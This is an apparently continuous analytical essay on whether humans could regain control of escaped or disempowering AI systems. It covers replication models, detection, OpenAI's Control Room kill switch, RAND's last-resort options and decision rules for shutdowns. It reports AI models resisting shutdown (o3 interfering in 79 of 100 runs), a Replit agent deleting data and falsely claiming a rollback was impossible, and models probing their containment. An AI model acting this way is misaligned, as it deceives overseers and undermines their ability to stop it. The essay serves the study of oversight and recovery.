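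Jedlička objects that Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh include only feedback that makes matters worse, and leave out resistance. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, the Writers Guild of America demanded rules on the use of AI. Jedlička also expects countries to diverge, because the European Union protects workers more strongly and China's government controls its companies more tightly. A country that kept people in charge could supply the teachers that the tax office needed.

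This is a good objection to any claim that permanent disempowerment is the expected outcome. It is weaker evidence that people could recover from disempowerment, because resistance can fail, and Jedlička concedes that the direct effects of the machine-breaking were often short-lived. Some of Jedlička's other mechanisms could make disempowerment harder to reverse. People whose jobs depend on AI may defend it, and sunk costs and routines can lock a society into a choice even when better ones exist.

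### A line without a date

The most useful evidence would come from organisations that try to take work back from AI. Klarna managed it, but at a time when plenty of people still knew how to do customer service. If such reversals stay about as easy while AI spreads, Gruetzemacher's classification will look more plausible. If they get steadily harder, or if the organisations that attempt them go out of business, Kulveit and colleagues will have a stronger case. Trials should cover several connected tasks at once, because the tax office could pass a test of each task separately and still be unable to take them all back together.

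Countries that depend on oil revenue already provide some evidence. Kulveit and colleagues use them to illustrate what can happen when a government doesn't rely on taxing its citizens' work. Norway is a partial counterexample, since it was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. But Norway still needs its people for almost everything besides revenue, so we can't learn much from it about a country that doesn't need them at all.

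The irreversibility criterion still applies when control is lost gradually. A society that can take its decisions back from AI differs from one that can't, even if nobody can say exactly when the change happened. A failed attempt to regain control would reveal that the society could no longer do so, but it might have lost the ability years earlier.

When control is lost gradually, the criterion has to be applied to the condition a society is in, with a stated deadline for recovery, rather than to individual incidents. The tax office would learn very little by asking each year whether it could cancel the latest delegation, and much more by counting the people who could still do the work and calculating how long they would need to train the rest. A register of AI incidents would not contain this information, because the office would have had no incidents to report in all ten years.

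## Can anyone tell beforehand whether control could be regained?

People can test many of the steps a recovery would need, but they can't be sure beforehand that they would regain control of an AI system that worked against them. The tax office could calculate when it would lose the ability to take its tasks back, because it could count its trained staff and the agents didn't interfere. Responders to an escaped system would need to know how many copies exist, how fast they spread and how quickly people can find them, but nobody has good figures for any of these.

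### What success proves and failure doesn't

A single success shows that a loss of control was recoverable. If engineers shut down a runaway system on Thursday, there was a way to shut it down on Wednesday too, whether or not anyone knew it. A hundred failures show only that those attempts did not work, and the next engineer may think of something new. To prove that control can't be regained, somebody would have to rule out every possible method, including those nobody has thought of yet.

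Setting a deadline helps only partly. Suppose a government gives its engineers ten days to return the power grid to manual operation, and they miss the deadline. The government then knows that their plan did not restore control in time, but not whether another plan would have.

A success can also turn out to be temporary, as OpenAI's did when its recovery of 6 July lasted two days. The dormant copies that Gruetzemacher warns about could have the same effect. How reassuring a quiet period should be depends on what a surviving copy would be doing. Say there is a 10 per cent chance that responders missed one, and an active copy has a 20 per cent chance of giving itself away each week. After ten quiet weeks, the probability that a copy survives is:

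(0.1 × 0.8¹⁰) / (0.1 × 0.8¹⁰ + 0.9) ≈ 0.01

Ten weeks of silence can reduce the probability that a dormant copy remains to about 1 per cent. But if the copy has only a 1 per cent chance of giving itself away each week, the probability is still 9 per cent. People who don't know which kind of copy they are looking for can't tell how strongly the silence suggests that none remains.

Past recoveries are also a poor guide to the worst cases. Aviation is safe partly because investigators can study crashes afterward. No record of past losses of control could include one that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to record it. If people survived but remained powerless, they could record only that they had not yet recovered, and generations later their descendants might still disagree about whether to keep trying.

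### A small error that reverses the verdict

A simple model shows how much can depend on a quantity that responders can't measure. Its numbers are invented for illustration and are not estimates for any real system. Copies of an escaped system multiply by 1.5 each day, and responders then remove a share *s* of them:

copies tomorrow = copies today × 1.5 × (1 − *s*)

If responders remove 40 per cent of the copies each day, the number is multiplied by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so it shrinks. If they remove 30 per cent, it is multiplied by 1.5 × 0.7 = 1.05, so it grows. The break-even share is one third. Starting from 1,000 copies, the two cases develop like this:

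| Day | Copies if *s* = 0.4 | Copies if *s* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 7 | 478 | 1,407 |
| 30 | 42 | 4,322 |
| 60 | 2 | 18,679 |

Responders know how many copies they have removed, but *s* is a share of all the copies, including those they haven't found. If they know of 1,000 and remove 400, they will put *s* at 0.4 and expect the number of copies to fall. But if another 333 are running undetected, the true share is 0.3 and the number is growing. An error in the growth rate can mislead them in the same way. With *s* at 0.4, the number would grow if the copies multiplied by 1.7 a day instead of 1.5.

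In the model so far, responders remove the same share of copies however many there are. A real team has limited staff, so suppose it can remove at most 1,000 copies a day. The break-even point is then 2,000 copies, because that many produce 1,000 new ones a day.

A one-day delay in detection can then decide whether control is regained. A single copy on day 0 becomes about 1,478 copies by day 18 and 2,217 by day 19. A team that starts work on day 18 removes the last copy four days later. A team with the same capacity that starts on day 19 faces about 3,098 copies after four days, and the number keeps rising. Doubling the team's capacity moves the last safe starting date only from day 18 to day 20, and a tenfold increase moves it to day 24.

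On day 18, an expert could correctly say that the team was still able to regain control. By day 19 that would be false, although neither the AI system nor the team had changed.

Gruetzemacher suggests that catastrophic losses of control may often be easier to detect and verify than smaller ones. That is plausible, since 2,217 copies are easier to notice than 20. But by the time a system has spread widely enough to be easy to notice, the team may no longer be able to regain control.

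The model leaves out a lot. Copies would eventually run short of computers, and responders might find a way to disable every copy at once. Some escaped systems might not copy themselves at all. Still, any realistic forecast would need figures for growth, removal and detection, so the available evidence on each matters.

### What tests of separate abilities can show

The tests most relevant to the growth rate measure autonomous replication, an AI system's ability to copy itself and keep the copies running without help. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) found two suitable studies, one with weak evidence that AI systems have this ability and one with weak evidence that they don't. They rated the evidence "speculative", so there is no solid estimate to replace the model's figure of 1.5.

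Their review covers 19 studies and eight properties that could contribute to a loss of control. These include replication, strategic deception, self-preservation, persuasion and situational awareness (roughly, a model's knowledge of what it is and what situation it is in). Three of the researchers independently rated each study on whether it measured the intended property, whether it covered all of that property, and whether its results would hold outside the experiment. They settled disagreements by majority vote.

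Overall, Uuk and colleagues judge loss of control "weakly plausible" on this evidence. The phrase describes the strength and direction of the evidence, not a probability. The evidence was weak even though they chose studies partly for their influence, which probably favoured striking positive results.

None of the 19 studies did well on the third point, whether results would hold in the real world. Somani and colleagues had also warned that models may behave differently in tests. Better experiments can fix some of this, but perhaps not for the most dangerous abilities. The most convincing test of whether a system could survive on the internet against determined opposition would be to release it and try to remove it, which no responsible researcher would do. Uuk and colleagues therefore think there may be a limit to how good this evidence can get, and that this limit is not evidence for or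 against models having the abilities.

The judgements also depend on how strictly people score the studies. For situational awareness, the verdict is "weakly implausible", but strict scoring would make it "highly implausible" and generous scoring could make it "weakly plausible". The review includes only models from mid-2025 or earlier, so it doesn't cover the agents that broke into Hugging Face a year later.

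Even perfect scores on all eight properties wouldn't settle whether people could regain control. The review doesn't model how the properties work together or measure what responders could do. A model that excels at deception and replication might still be easy to stop if it could run only in three data centres whose owners were ready to act.

### How well can people detect a loss of control?

Responders can't act until somebody notices a problem. Somani and colleagues found in 2025 that detection relied on pre-release tests and developers' own monitoring, with limited checking by independent evaluators. Experts also disagreed about which warning signs were best. Models that anyone can download are harder to monitor because people can run and modify them with little oversight.

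Uuk and colleagues want governments to support monitoring of models after release, but warn that monitoring won't be enough. In the most severe cases, people might not be able to detect the loss of control, trace it to its source or recover from it.

None of this gives a figure for how late detection would be, and the same delay can matter a great deal or not at all, depending on when it occurs. In the illustrative model, delaying detection from day 5 to day 8 would do no harm, but delaying it from day 18 to day 19 would decide the outcome.

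### How much does a 35-second stop prove?

Whether people can halt a model is easier to test, because they can give the order and time the result. In an early test that depended on the model's cooperation, Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI behaviour, told models that they would be shut down partway through a task. In the first trials, OpenAI's o3 model interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. Clearer instructions that shutdown took priority reduced the interference but did not eliminate it in every model.

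OpenAI has since built a system that can stop a model without the model's cooperation. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the jobs running on the company's research computers and can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, a running job must keep sending requests to the company's computers to generate the model's next output. Once someone marks the job for termination, the computers reject its next request. The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from stored permissions that take time to update, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate it.

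If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the computers refuse all requests that depend on it until it works again. 凤凰网 reports that the system covers all of OpenAI's research on its most advanced models and that the company is extending it to other research. OpenAI's public services run on a separate, more centralised architecture with its own emergency procedures.

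The 35 seconds start when someone decides to intervene or, in 凤凰网's version, when Control Room receives the order. Neither version includes the time needed to notice a problem or decide how to respond. Olivier (2026), in *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter*, links the new system to an earlier alert that did not produce the expected stop. A faster shutdown would help in a case like September's, when a monitor raised the alarm within minutes but the automatic shutdown failed. It would not have helped on 27 June, when staff saw the alert and decided to let the test continue.

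The brake also works only on computers that OpenAI controls, so it couldn't stop a copy of a model on somebody else's server. Halting a model's output doesn't necessarily stop ordinary software that the model has already started, as the housing association found when its suspended agent's letters went out again on Monday. The 35-second figure is therefore good evidence about one kind of containment but little evidence about removal. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that researchers don't yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them.

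OpenAI also tests whether models can escape containment in the first place. Its strongest models continually look for weaknesses in the containment around its training runs, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. This is a good way to find the weaknesses that today's models can detect, but a more capable successor inside the same containment might find others.

Companies could combine all this evidence into a safety case, like the one whose assumptions failed in September. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published eight days after that failure, calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because unexpected complexity emerges at each new level of AI capability. Aircraft engineers can learn a lot about a new wing from earlier ones, but it is less clear how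 much AI developers can learn about their next model from the current one.

### Emergency measures that nobody can rehearse

If an AI system had already spread around the world, a company's own means of stopping it would no longer be enough. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND paper (Vermeer, 2025), examines three last resorts that the United States might be able to use alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect.

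One way to try to regain control is to explode nuclear warheads in space, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Each explosion would produce a strong enough pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the Earth's land, or 15 million square kilometres, would take about 150 explosions. Buildings weaken the pulse, and large data centres may be especially well shielded. Other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for an attack and retaliate. People would also have to be sure that the pulse would damage the AI system more than it weakened their own ability to fight it.

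Vermeer thinks it is probably impossible to know how an electromagnetic pulse would affect electronics without setting one off. A realistic test would cause much of the damage that people would hesitate to inflict even in an emergency.

Another last resort is to shut down the internet, which might slow the system's spread and make it harder for its copies to coordinate. The internet has more than 1,000 active exchange points, where networks connect, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Vermeer considers it physically impossible to disconnect them all in time. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI system, and people would then have to organise its removal without the internet.

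The third measure is to release other AI programs that would compete with the rogue system for computing power or hunt it down. Vermeer considers this relatively more likely to work, but highly speculative. A program independent enough to beat the rogue system might itself be hard to control, while one with strict limits might lose.

Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to offer a reliable solution. That is a reason not to count on them as a last resort, but it doesn't prove that a worldwide escape would be irreversible. Vermeer deliberately leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to particular data centres, and expects that countries with plans agreed in advance would have more options. A failed search for a reliable method, like a failed attempt to stop a system, doesn't rule out later success.

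Exercises can test the people who would have to choose among such measures. *Infinite Potential*, a RAND paper by Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), describes four runs of a scenario in which rogue AI agents launch a worldwide cyberattack. Participants played senior US security officials who had to work out what the attack meant for national security, discuss what to do and recommend a response. An exercise like this can reveal that nobody knows who has the authority to act, but it can't show whether the response would work, because its designers decide what the rogue agents can do.

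### Judging while the event unfolds

Once an event is under way, people have new evidence but less time. The Institute for Security and Technology proposes a warning scale for such situations, modelled partly on national terrorism alerts. It uses seven warning signs: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, acquiring resources without authorisation, pursuing unintended goals learned in training, and gradually drifting away from safe behaviour.

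| Level | What people observe |
|---|---|
| 0 (baseline) | No warning signs in research, testing or real use |
| 1 (low) | Warning signs only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 (medium) | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies that find the same sign |
| 3 (high) | A consistent pattern of incidents, with two or more signs in the same system |
| 4 (severe) | Widespread incidents, three or more signs in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm |
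| 5 (emergency) | Compromised controls, ineffective corrections and harm on a large scale |

The scale also has a threshold above which loss of control is "beyond reversible intervention". It explains this as meaning that people can't return the systems to a safe state *without destructive measures*. If destructive measures would work, control can still be regained, so in Gruetzemacher's terms recovery is "extremely costly" but may not be "impossible". An official who took the phrase to mean that the loss was irreversible could give up while there was still something to try.

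The lower levels mostly measure how often worrying behaviour appears across many AI systems, while Level 5 describes an emergency in progress. The first serious escape could therefore raise the level from 1 to 5 in a day, without the pattern of smaller incidents that the middle levels describe.

One event can also fit several levels. The Institute links the Replit deletion to three of its signs: deception, self-preserving behaviour and scheming. This combination, along with concealment and measurable harm, points to Level 4, but the deletion was also an isolated incident in real use, which points to Level 2. Replit could have withdrawn the agent at any time, and the most serious obstacle to recovering the data was the agent's false claim that a rollback was impossible. The scale is more useful for recording how an AI system behaves than for judging whether people can stop it.

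The Institute for Security and Technology acknowledges three limits of its own. Future systems may escape control in ways nobody foresees. By Level 4, the systems concerned may already be widely used. And AI can act faster than people can respond, so there may be too little time to contain a severe problem once it is detected. The Institute takes no position on which level the world has reached.

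Responders can sometimes estimate how many copies of an escaped system they have missed, which is better than watching for signs. Ecologists use a similar method to count fish. Suppose two teams search independently, and one finds 400 copies, the other finds 300, and 100 are on both lists. The second team found a quarter of the first team's copies, so it has probably found about a quarter of all copies, which puts the total at around 1,200. Together the teams have found 600, so about half are still missing.

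An estimate like this would replace the most important unknown in the growth model with a number responders could update daily. But it assumes that all copies are about equally easy to find. If some are much better hidden than the rest, both teams will miss them, and the estimate will be too low when accuracy matters most.

### Before, during and after

Some judgements about recovery become firmer as an event goes on, while others stay open even after it appears to be over.

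| Question | Before the event | During it | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can an operator halt a known model on its own computers? | Yes, tests can show this | An attempt gives the answer | Logs can confirm it, if they are reliable |
| Have people found every copy? | The question doesn't arise yet | They can only estimate | Confidence may grow with time, but certainty is unlikely |
| Would a particular plan work in time? | Calculation can show that some plans would fail, and drills can test parts of the rest | Progress is evidence, if people can measure it | Success shows that it could work, while failure shows only that it did not work this time |
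| Is control impossible to regain? | Only a forecast | Repeated failure makes it more likely | Success disproves it, but continued failure doesn't prove it |

Before an event, it is much easier to show that a plan for regaining control would fail than that it would succeed, because success also depends on what the AI system does in response. If 10,000 machines each need a visit from a technician, and 50 technicians can each repair ten a day, the work will take 20 days, so people can rule out a one-week plan without running a drill.

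During an event, the answer may change faster than officials can agree on it, as it did between days 18 and 19. A report that control is recoverable is useful only if it includes the time of the assessment and the figures behind it. The figure for undiscovered copies deserves the most suspicion.

If people regain control and the system stays gone, investigators can prove afterwards that the loss was reversible. They can't get the same kind of proof that a loss is irreversible, however long they wait, because people might still regain control later. Survivors without control could only estimate how likely the loss was to be permanent.

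## How should an event be treated when nobody knows whether it is recoverable?

Officials facing an escaped AI system can decide how to respond without knowing whether they could regain control. They can compare the harm and expense of a drastic response with the loss it might prevent and the chance of that loss. A drastic response can be right even when the event is probably recoverable.

### When a drastic response is worth its cost

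Let *C* be the cost of treating an event as irrecoverable, *L* the loss if the event is irrecoverable and people fail to treat it that way, and *p* the chance that it is irrecoverable. If the drastic response would be certain to avert the loss, it is worthwhile when:

*pL* > *C*

Suppose an AI system is spreading through a country's computers. Shutting down the networks would cost $1 trillion, and losing control of the system for good would cost $20 trillion. The shutdown is worthwhile if *p*, the probability that control would otherwise be lost for good, is above 5 per cent. If officials put *p* at 10 per cent, the shutdown would avert an expected loss of $2 trillion, twice its cost, although there would be a 90 per cent chance that it was unnecessary.

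"Irrecoverable" here has to mean that ordinary methods would fail. If no method at all could restore control, the shutdown would only add $1 trillion to the loss.

Most drastic responses might also fail. If the response averts the loss with probability *e*, it is worthwhile when *peL* > *C*. If *e* is 40 per cent, the threshold for *p* rises from 5 to 12.5 per cent. At *p* = 10 per cent, the shutdown would avert an expected loss of $0.8 trillion at a cost of $1 trillion, so officials should not order it. For a worldwide internet shutdown, *e* might be very low, because Vermeer doubts that anyone could disconnect enough of the network in time.

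A very large *L* causes a different problem. With Apollo's figure of $543.5 trillion for human extinction, a fully effective $1 trillion shutdown is worthwhile at any *p* above about 0.2 per cent. Officials who acted at that threshold would order more than 500 shutdowns for each one that prevented extinction, and the combined cost would exceed the world's wealth. The formula leaves out this combined cost because it considers each alarm as if it were the only one. People might also disobey the next order after two or three false alarms.

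As the last section showed, *p* is hard to estimate. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, describes cases in which regulators know only that the risk of catastrophe is between 1 and 10 per cent. That range includes the 5 per cent threshold, so the calculation gives no answer. The costs may be no easier to estimate. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, argues that nobody can credibly identify the costs of misclassifying general-purpose AI models, because the models have so many possible uses. Kaivanto is writing about supervised trials of new products, but officials in an emergency would have the same difficulty.

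An article in Lawfare argues for "maximin" when probabilities are unknown, which means choosing the policy with the best worst-case outcome. If a shutdown would cost $1 trillion and losing control would cost $20 trillion, maximin favours a shutdown that is certain to work. But if the shutdown might fail, the worst case is paying for it and losing control anyway, for a total of $21 trillion. Read literally, maximin then recommends doing nothing. The article avoids this result by treating any regulation that reduces a meaningful catastrophic risk as justified. That seems too permissive, because it would approve a trillion-dollar measure that cut the risk from 10 per cent to 9.9 per cent.

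### The value of keeping an option open

The threshold calculation assumes that people must decide now. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed what changes when people can decide later, when they will know more. Their example was a redwood forest that the authorities could preserve or open to logging.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that logging is certain to be worth $100 million. The preserved forest is worth either $180 million or $10 million, with equal probability, and the authorities will learn which next year. The forest's average value is $95 million, so a simple comparison favours logging now.

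If the authorities wait, they can preserve the forest if it proves valuable and log it if it doesn't. Assuming that waiting costs nothing, the expected value is:

0.5 × 180 + 0.5 × 100 = $140 million

Waiting is therefore worth $40 million more than the best decision they could make today. Economists call this difference quasi-option value, which the OECD's *Quasi-option value* defines as the value of the information people gain by delaying an irreversible commitment.

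Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached a similar result using the example of a planned ring road through the public forests around Paris. He proved that officials who replace uncertain values with their averages will choose the irreversible action too often, even if they are not averse to risk. Logging the redwoods because 100 is more than 95 is an example of this mistake.

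The result has limits. According to the OECD, delay gains nothing if no new information will arrive, and it can be harmful if damage builds up in the meantime, as with global warming. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, a paper from the research institute Resources for the Future, finds that the irreversibility effect holds more widely than economists had recognised, but fails when people are very reluctant to give up consumption now for more later.

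An escaped AI system is more like global warming than like the forest, because it may spread while officials wait. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a paper on how companies adopt AI, repeats a warning from earlier research that a decision in stages is a real option only if people have a credible right to act later, a limit on their losses and a meaningful choice still to make. Officials who only watch a system copy itself have no limit on their losses and may lose the chance to act, so they first have to stop the spread to create an option.

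Suppose the officials in the first example can isolate the affected data centres for a day, at a cost of $50 billion. This keeps the system where it is, and by tomorrow investigators will know whether ordinary methods can remove it. If they can't, officials will order the full shutdown. With *p* at 10 per cent, the expected cost is:

$50 billion + 0.1 × $1,000 billion = $150 billion

Shutting everything down today would cost $1 trillion, and doing nothing would have an expected cost of $2 trillion. Isolation is much cheaper than either because it lets officials avoid a shutdown in the nine cases out of ten that don't need one. But if the investigators learned nothing, officials would face the same choice tomorrow after spending $50 billion.

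People can also keep options open before any system escapes. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, model a company that can expand a technology but never scale it back. The company learns about the dangers by expanding and by waiting, while a regulator limits how much it can expand in each period and revises the limit as evidence arrives. They prove that such a limit gives society the best guaranteed outcome, whatever the company privately knows and even if it cares too little about harm to others. The limit works because the company obeys it, so the proof supports restraint during development and deployment but does not extend to an escaped system, which would not obey.

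### When the precaution is irreversible too

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein turned the economists' reasoning into a rule for regulators, the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), he states that regulators who don't know how large or likely an irreversible harm is should buy an "option" to prevent it later. In *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (2018), he describes this as paying a premium to preserve the status quo while new information comes in.

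One objection is that every loss is irreversible in some sense. Sunstein (2008) accepts this in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, because time runs in only one direction. Someone who plays tennis this afternoon instead of working will never get the afternoon back. Losing a wisdom tooth is also permanent, so permanence alone doesn't justify special precautions.

Sunstein answers that people who worry about irreversible harm have one of two narrower ideas in mind. The first is the loss of flexibility, which option value measures. The second is the loss of something distinctive, such as a species of tiger, that people don't value in the way they value money. Humanity's loss of control over AI fits both. The second idea explains why any dollar figure for *L* leaves something out, but Sunstein adds that "distinctive" doesn't mean infinitely valuable. Distinctiveness therefore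 doesn't justify unlimited spending to avoid the smallest risk.

The other objection is that precautions can be irreversible too. A country that burns less coal may build nuclear power stations, which bring lasting risks, and it can't recover the money it spends on new equipment. Richard Posner, whose valuation of human extinction Apollo used, argues that cutting emissions early creates an option to slow global warming more cheaply later. Others have concluded from the same uncertainty that governments should spend less now, because the spending is itself irreversible. Sunstein replies that acting and waiting often both cause irreversible losses, so people have to compare how large and how likely those losses are. He concludes that for climate change, the comparison favours larger cuts in emissions.

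This objection applies especially to emergency shutdowns. Gruetzemacher warns that losing power could affect life-support equipment for billions of people, and that the most drastic class of response would probably disrupt medicine, food and water on the same scale. A shutdown can have irreversible effects even if engineers can switch the power back on after a week, because they can't revive a patient whose ventilator stopped on the second day.

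People can compare shutting off the power with leaving it on by counting expected deaths. Suppose a power shutdown would kill 50,000 people, and an otherwise unstoppable AI system would kill 10 million. If the shutdown were certain to work, it would save more people than it killed as long as *p*, the probability of those 10 million deaths without a shutdown, was above 0.5 per cent. If it had a 25 per cent chance of working, the threshold would be 2 per cent. Option value alone doesn't favour either choice, because both can cause irreversible deaths, but it does favour buying generators and storing food beforehand.

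Gruetzemacher would reserve the most drastic shutdowns for cases with "extremely high-confidence verification" and approval at the highest political level, but concedes that such confidence may not come quickly. This conflicts with the calculation, because if a shutdown is worthwhile at 2 per cent, officials who wait until they are nearly certain will fail to act in most of the cases where they should. The stricter standard makes more sense if early estimates of *p* tend to be much too high, as they might be in the first hours of a frightening event, but nobody has a record of such estimates to check.

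### Three rules for an unfolding event

Officials could presume that an event is recoverable until someone proves otherwise, presume that it is irrecoverable once *p* passes a set threshold, or escalate in steps that they can undo. The table shows the expected costs of these rules in the earlier example, in billions of dollars. The threshold for the second rule is 5 per cent, and the first step of the third is the one-day isolation. If isolation fails to hold an unstoppable system, the country loses the full $20 trillion.

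| Chance that ordinary methods would fail | Presume recoverable | Presume irrecoverable above 5% | Escalate, if isolation always holds | Escalate, if isolation holds half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 20 | 20 | 51 | 61 |
| 1% | 200 | 200 | 60 | 155 |
| 10% | 2,000 | 1,000 | 150 | 1,100 |

**Presuming that the event is recoverable** does the least expected harm if the chance that it is irrecoverable is 0.1 per cent, and the presumption would be right about nearly every misbehaving agent. But proof that an event is irrecoverable may come only after the loss has happened. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) observes that regulators often put off decisions until the "evidentiary burden" is satisfied. It argues that acting early can pass a cost-benefit test because the costs often grow only steadily, as when a company installs extra safeguards after worrying test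 results. The copies of an escaped system, by contrast, can multiply. The argument doesn't extend to a long power cut, because the harm rises sharply when hospitals run out of fuel for their generators.

**Presuming that the event is irrecoverable once the probability passes a set threshold** makes officials act before they have proof, but a single threshold can't suit every response. If isolating the data centres were certain to avert the loss, it would be worth $50 billion at any *p* above 0.25 per cent, while the network shutdown is worth its cost only above 5 per cent. A rule with one cut-off would delay the cheap measure or order the expensive one too soon. A small error in *p* could also change the whole response, since with a cut-off of 5 per cent officials would do nothing at 4.9 and shut down the network at 5.1. An attacker who wanted to cause a shutdown might only have to make an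 ordinary incident look worse.

Officials should also record their estimate of *p* separately from their response, because an event labelled "irrecoverable" when *p* is 10 per cent is still probably recoverable.

**Escalating in steps that people can undo** does best at 1 per cent, and at 10 per cent if isolation is reliable. The rule assumes that the event won't get worse before the next step. An AI system working against people could treat the first step as a warning and use the day to spread. The last steps, such as cutting off the power, may also have effects that nobody can undo, so the rule gives officials no guidance when they need it most. Gruetzemacher warns that being able to undo a step does not always mean people should undo it soon.

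Officials may also choose the wrong steps if they don't know what caused the event. In the RAND exercise on rogue AI agents, participants first had to respond to a huge cyberattack of unknown origin, and learned only about a week later in the scenario that AI agents had caused it. Smith and colleagues report that the participants favoured "very different and mutually incompatible responses" depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists, a rogue AI or someone else. A government that had already retaliated against China would have trouble asking for its help after learning that AI agents were responsible. Officials should therefore start with steps that make sense under every likely explanation, such as disconnecting infected machines in their own country.

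Participants also wanted a detailed response plan in place before any such crisis. The plan would need to specify when officials should skip a step in the escalation. In the example, with *p* at 10 per cent, they should go straight to the full shutdown if isolation has more than about a 45 per cent chance of failing to contain an unstoppable system.
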